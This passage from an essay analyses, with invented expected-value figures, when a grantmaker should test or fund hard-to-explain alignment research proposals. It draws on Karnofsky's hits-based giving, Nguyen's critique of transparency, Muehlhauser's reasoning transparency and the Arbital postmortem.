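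An experiment could have each volunteer study with two tutors in random order, one teaching Yudkowsky's case and the other Thorstad's. A month later, the volunteers would restate both cases, and people who hold each view would grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. If the volunteers who pass end up with similar views whichever tutor came first, missing background probably caused their disagreement. If they agree with whichever tutor they heard last, the experiment has measured persuasion. If they pass but remain as divided as before, they must disagree about the premises or about how far to trust long arguments.

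## Deciding when sound and weak reasoning still look alike

A grantmaker has to answer an applicant within months, long before anyone could finish an experiment like that. She may have heard a good example and read one enthusiastic review, and still think the reasoning is probably weak. She might still be right to fund the work, because the decision also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

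### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a grant costs 1,000, weak work produces nothing, and sound work is worth 5,000 in the same units. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If she backs weak work, she loses 1,000. If she rejects sound work, she misses a gain of 4,000. She should therefore make the grant if the chance that the proposal is sound is greater than

cost of the grant / value of sound work = 1,000 / 5,000 = 20%.

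If sound work is worth 20,000, the chance that the work is sound only has to be greater than 5%. The more valuable the work would be if sound, the less explanation she needs before paying for it.

Now suppose each proposal has a 25% chance of being sound. As in the earlier example, a test costs 100, and 70% of sound proposals and 14% of weak ones pass it. If she funds 100 proposals without testing them, she spends 100,000 and gets work worth 125,000 from the 25 sound ones, a gain of 250 per proposal. If she tests them first, an average of 17.5 sound proposals and 10.5 weak ones pass. She then spends 10,000 on tests and 28,000 on grants and gets work worth 87,500, a gain of 495 per proposal.

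| Value of sound work | Gain if she funds without testing | Gain if she tests and funds what passes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −500 | −30 | Reject without testing |
| 5,000 | 250 | 495 | Test first |
| 20,000 | 4,000 | 3,120 | Fund without testing |

Testing does badly in the last row because, of every hundred proposals, 7.5 are sound but fail the test. A proposal that fails still has about a 10% chance of being sound, which is twice the chance she needs to justify funding it when sound work is worth 20,000. She should fund the proposal whatever the result, so she has no reason to pay for the test. With these figures, testing is the best choice only if sound work is worth between about 2,170 and 8,270.

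### Harm and inflated stakes

Weak work can do harm. For example, a flawed safety method might persuade a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. If each weak project does 5,000 of harm on top of the wasted grant, the gain from funding without testing in the last row falls from 4,000 to 250, while the gain from testing first falls only to 2,595. Testing becomes the better choice again once the harm reaches about 1,360 per weak project.

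Decisions that could cause harm can require a far higher standard than grants do. Suppose a laboratory would gain 1,000 by releasing a safe system and do 100,000 of damage by releasing an unsafe one. It should release the system only if the probability that the system is safe is above 100,000/101,000, or about 99%. An argument that nobody outside the team can follow may therefore justify a modest grant but fall far short of justifying a release.

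Proposers can also exaggerate the value of their work. In alignment this is easy to do sincerely, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone will put an enormous value on preventing it. The estimate may depend on the same argument that the funder can't follow. If she exempts any proposal from the test when its author says it is worth 20,000, people with weak proposals will learn to say so. Once the share of sound proposals falls from 25% to 10%, testing is better even if sound work is worth 20,000 (a gain of 1,104 with testing and 1,000 without). She should make her own estimate of what success would be worth and apply it to every proposal on the same problem.

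The example also ignores what else the money could fund. If her other grants typically produce two and a half times what they cost, each wasted 1,000 costs her 2,500, and testing comes out slightly ahead in the last row too.

### How much explanation to demand

Holden Karnofsky's *Hits-based Giving* (2016) defends funding work without a full explanation. Karnofsky was then one of two people who had to approve every Open Philanthropy grant, and he was willing to support work with more than a 90% chance of failing if success would be valuable enough. He considered a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as good as one certain to prevent 500. He suspected that much of the good philanthropy does comes from a few enormous successes, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farming research that led to the Green Revolution.

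Karnofsky did not expect to justify every such grant fully in writing. He feared that staff would avoid a good grant because the case for it was too complex to write up, and he thought other funders often neglect ideas that are hard to explain. Open Philanthropy therefore tried to have staff argue for a grant internally and, after its basic approval, have other people write up their case for the public. He still questioned staff about the most doubtful parts of their reasoning, and he thought it would be a bad sign if no expert agreed with them. In a late-2025 newsletter by Jeremy Klemin, the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, still counted hits-based giving among its essential concepts.

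The main objection is that for years nobody can tell a funder who takes good risks from one who is merely overconfident. Karnofsky admitted both the appearance of overconfidence and a real risk of it. If each grant has a 10% chance of success, there is about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that the first 20 will all fail, so even a long run of failures is weak evidence that the funder is choosing badly. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to have it done. Hoffman, in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, was harsher about Karnofsky's wider movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He compared it to a three-year-old who put the stickers on her behaviour chart herself and seemed to expect her parents to be proud.

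An older post, from when Open Philanthropy was still part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives a partial answer, which is that a funder can accept projects that might fail if it can recognise the failure and discuss it in public. For an alignment grant, this would mean writing down in advance what failure would look like, even if nobody can write down the full case for success.

Karnofsky's fear that staff would avoid grants they couldn't explain is one case of a more general problem. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen argues that experts often act on reasons that outsiders can't assess, so requiring them to justify themselves to outsiders pressures them to use other reasons. He builds on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who warned in 2002 that such demands encourage people to give false reasons in public. Nguyen thinks these demands can also change what experts do. An expert may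 drop any project she can't justify to the public or, worse, start to choose projects because the public can see their point.

One of his cases is Charity Navigator, which for much of its history rated charities mainly on how little they spent on overhead. Donors found this measure sensible, and charities cut their costs until some had too few staff to work well. In another, members of Congress accused the National Endowment for the Arts of mishandling money because the plays it funded had sold too few tickets. An alignment researcher under similar pressure might choose work that makes a striking demonstration over a problem that takes a year to explain.

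This loss doesn't appear in the grant calculation, because a funder never sees the proposals that her test discourages. Suppose sound work is worth 5,000 and five of the 25 researchers with sound ideas stop applying. The gain from testing falls from 495 to 360 per original proposal, still more than the 250 from funding everyone. About nine of the 25 would have to stop applying before testing lost its advantage.

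Nguyen's argument is strongest when the people under scrutiny really are experts, but a funder judging an illegible proposal doesn't know whether the applicants are. He accepts that outsiders find it very hard to distinguish corruption from the pursuit of something subtle, and that aggressive scrutiny may be necessary when the stakes are highest. He also thinks scrutiny is more justified when a decision requires expertise that the experts lack. Programmers who build software to predict which offenders will reoffend, for instance, have no special knowledge of fairness. Alignment researchers are in a similar position when they tell a government how much risk the public should accept.

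Nguyen would rather have other experts do the checking, since they are less likely to misunderstand. But the public then has to trust those experts, and it has less reason to trust them the closer they are to the people they check.

Luke Muehlhauser, also at Open Philanthropy, described a less demanding kind of openness in *Reasoning Transparency* (2017). He wanted readers to be able to work out how much an analysis should change their minds. He mainly advises writers to begin with a summary, say which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. That support might be a study they read carefully, several they skimmed, an expert they can't assess, or a vague impression from conversations. If they can't summarise their reasoning, they should say so.

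Fuller openness takes a lot of work. Muehlhauser describes a GiveWell review of one malaria charity that had 125 endnotes, and he thought this much detail would not be worth the effort for most analysts. His employer, Open Philanthropy, came to a similar view of its own work. Its *Update on How We're Thinking about Openness and Information Sharing* says it no longer aims to explain its thinking so completely that outsiders could criticise the reasoning behind every decision. *Why we don't write in detail about every grant* adds that detailed public accounts of grants would no longer be the default.

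Muehlhauser's approach avoids some of the harm that Nguyen describes, because a researcher can admit to relying on trained intuition instead of inventing a more popular reason. It also guards against a weakness in Karnofsky's procedure, where people who write up a decision afterwards may publish better reasons than the ones that led to it.

But an honest label doesn't let anyone check the reasoning. A person with a weak argument can sincerely call it a complex argument that seems strong. Muehlhauser presents a passage on AI risk as a good example. Its authors say that their reasoning is hard to summarise, that it comes from reading and many informal conversations, and that interested readers could turn to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. This is a candid appeal to missing context, but it refers readers to an entire book, a habit Muehlhauser criticises in scientific papers. The label still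 helps a funder decide what to test. If an applicant's whole case depends on one impression from conversations, the funder can ask who took part in them.

### Who should pay for the explanation

Better explanations would make many of these decisions easier. Nicholas Kross (2023), in *No, You Need to Write Clearer*, holds the writer wholly responsible for providing them. Alignment researchers can't send a newcomer who rejects the basics to a textbook, as biologists can, because they don't agree on the basics themselves. Kross therefore wants them to write down the steps they would normally skip and to explain each concept in several ways. Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Authors Have a Responsibility to Communicate Clearly*, objects when readers defend a mistaken author by saying that he was only being sloppy and meant something else. This defense gives the author less reason to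 be clear and leaves readers to work out what he meant.

Kross qualified the rule three days after publishing the post, conceding that the post was unclear in places, that an unclear idea isn't necessarily false, and that clarity matters less in small groups that already share assumptions. Five months later, Kross added that the post had ignored people with half-formed ideas, who may need to discuss them before they can explain them well.

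A writer who makes an explanation clearer usually saves readers more time in total than the writer spends. If 50 evaluators each need ten hours to understand a bad explanation and four to understand a good one, a writer who spends 100 hours improving the bad one saves them 300. But the writer does all of the extra work and the readers get most of the benefit, which helps explain why research debt builds up.

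Arbital was an attempt to solve this problem with software. Yudkowsky proposed it in 2014, and Alexei Andreev began building it early the next year. Each page could teach some concepts and require others, and the site would use these links to choose a sequence of pages that taught each reader the prerequisites they lacked. The team soon concentrated on mathematics, because it thought that a site about AI safety, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would not gain general acceptance.

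Andreev (2018), in *Arbital postmortem*, recalls that everyone wanted to read intuitive explanations of mathematics but almost nobody would write them. At its busiest, Arbital had about a dozen regular writers and 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom came from an older guide by Yudkowsky. Pages that had to make sense both alone and in a sequence were especially hard to write. Andreev also blames the team's decisions. The team kept adding features instead of looking for users, and for a long time it relied on Yudkowsky, the only person seriously using the product, to say what to build. It also spent too long adjusting the prerequisite system for about 30 pages.

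In the comments, someone the team had asked to write about mathematics explained why they never did. They happily answered questions on another website, where a particular person was confused about a particular thing and thanked them afterwards. On Arbital, they would have had to imagine every possible reader and rely on other people's pages that they had not checked. They would have found it easier to explain logarithms to several people, one at a time, than to write one page for everyone.

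The project ended in 2017. LessWrong took over its pages in February 2025 and kept the old prerequisite links, but writers could not use that feature for new pages, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. We can't tell whether such a site would help readers, because Arbital never had enough pages for a proper test. The team built the software but couldn't find enough people willing to write explanations without pay. Language models can now draft pages for any reader you describe, but someone who holds the view being explained still has to check that a draft is faithful to it.

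A funder could pay for this work. Suppose again that sound work is worth 5,000, and that an editor's help raises the share of sound proposals that pass the test from 70% to 90%. That adds five sound grants per hundred proposals, each with a gain of 4,000, so the help is worth up to 200 per proposal. If the help also makes weak proposals persuasive enough that 30% of them pass instead of 14%, she wastes another 12 grants per hundred proposals and the help is worth only 80 per proposal. She should therefore look for an editor who questions every step he can't follow and doesn't hide gaps in the argument. The researcher would also have a specific confused reader to write for.
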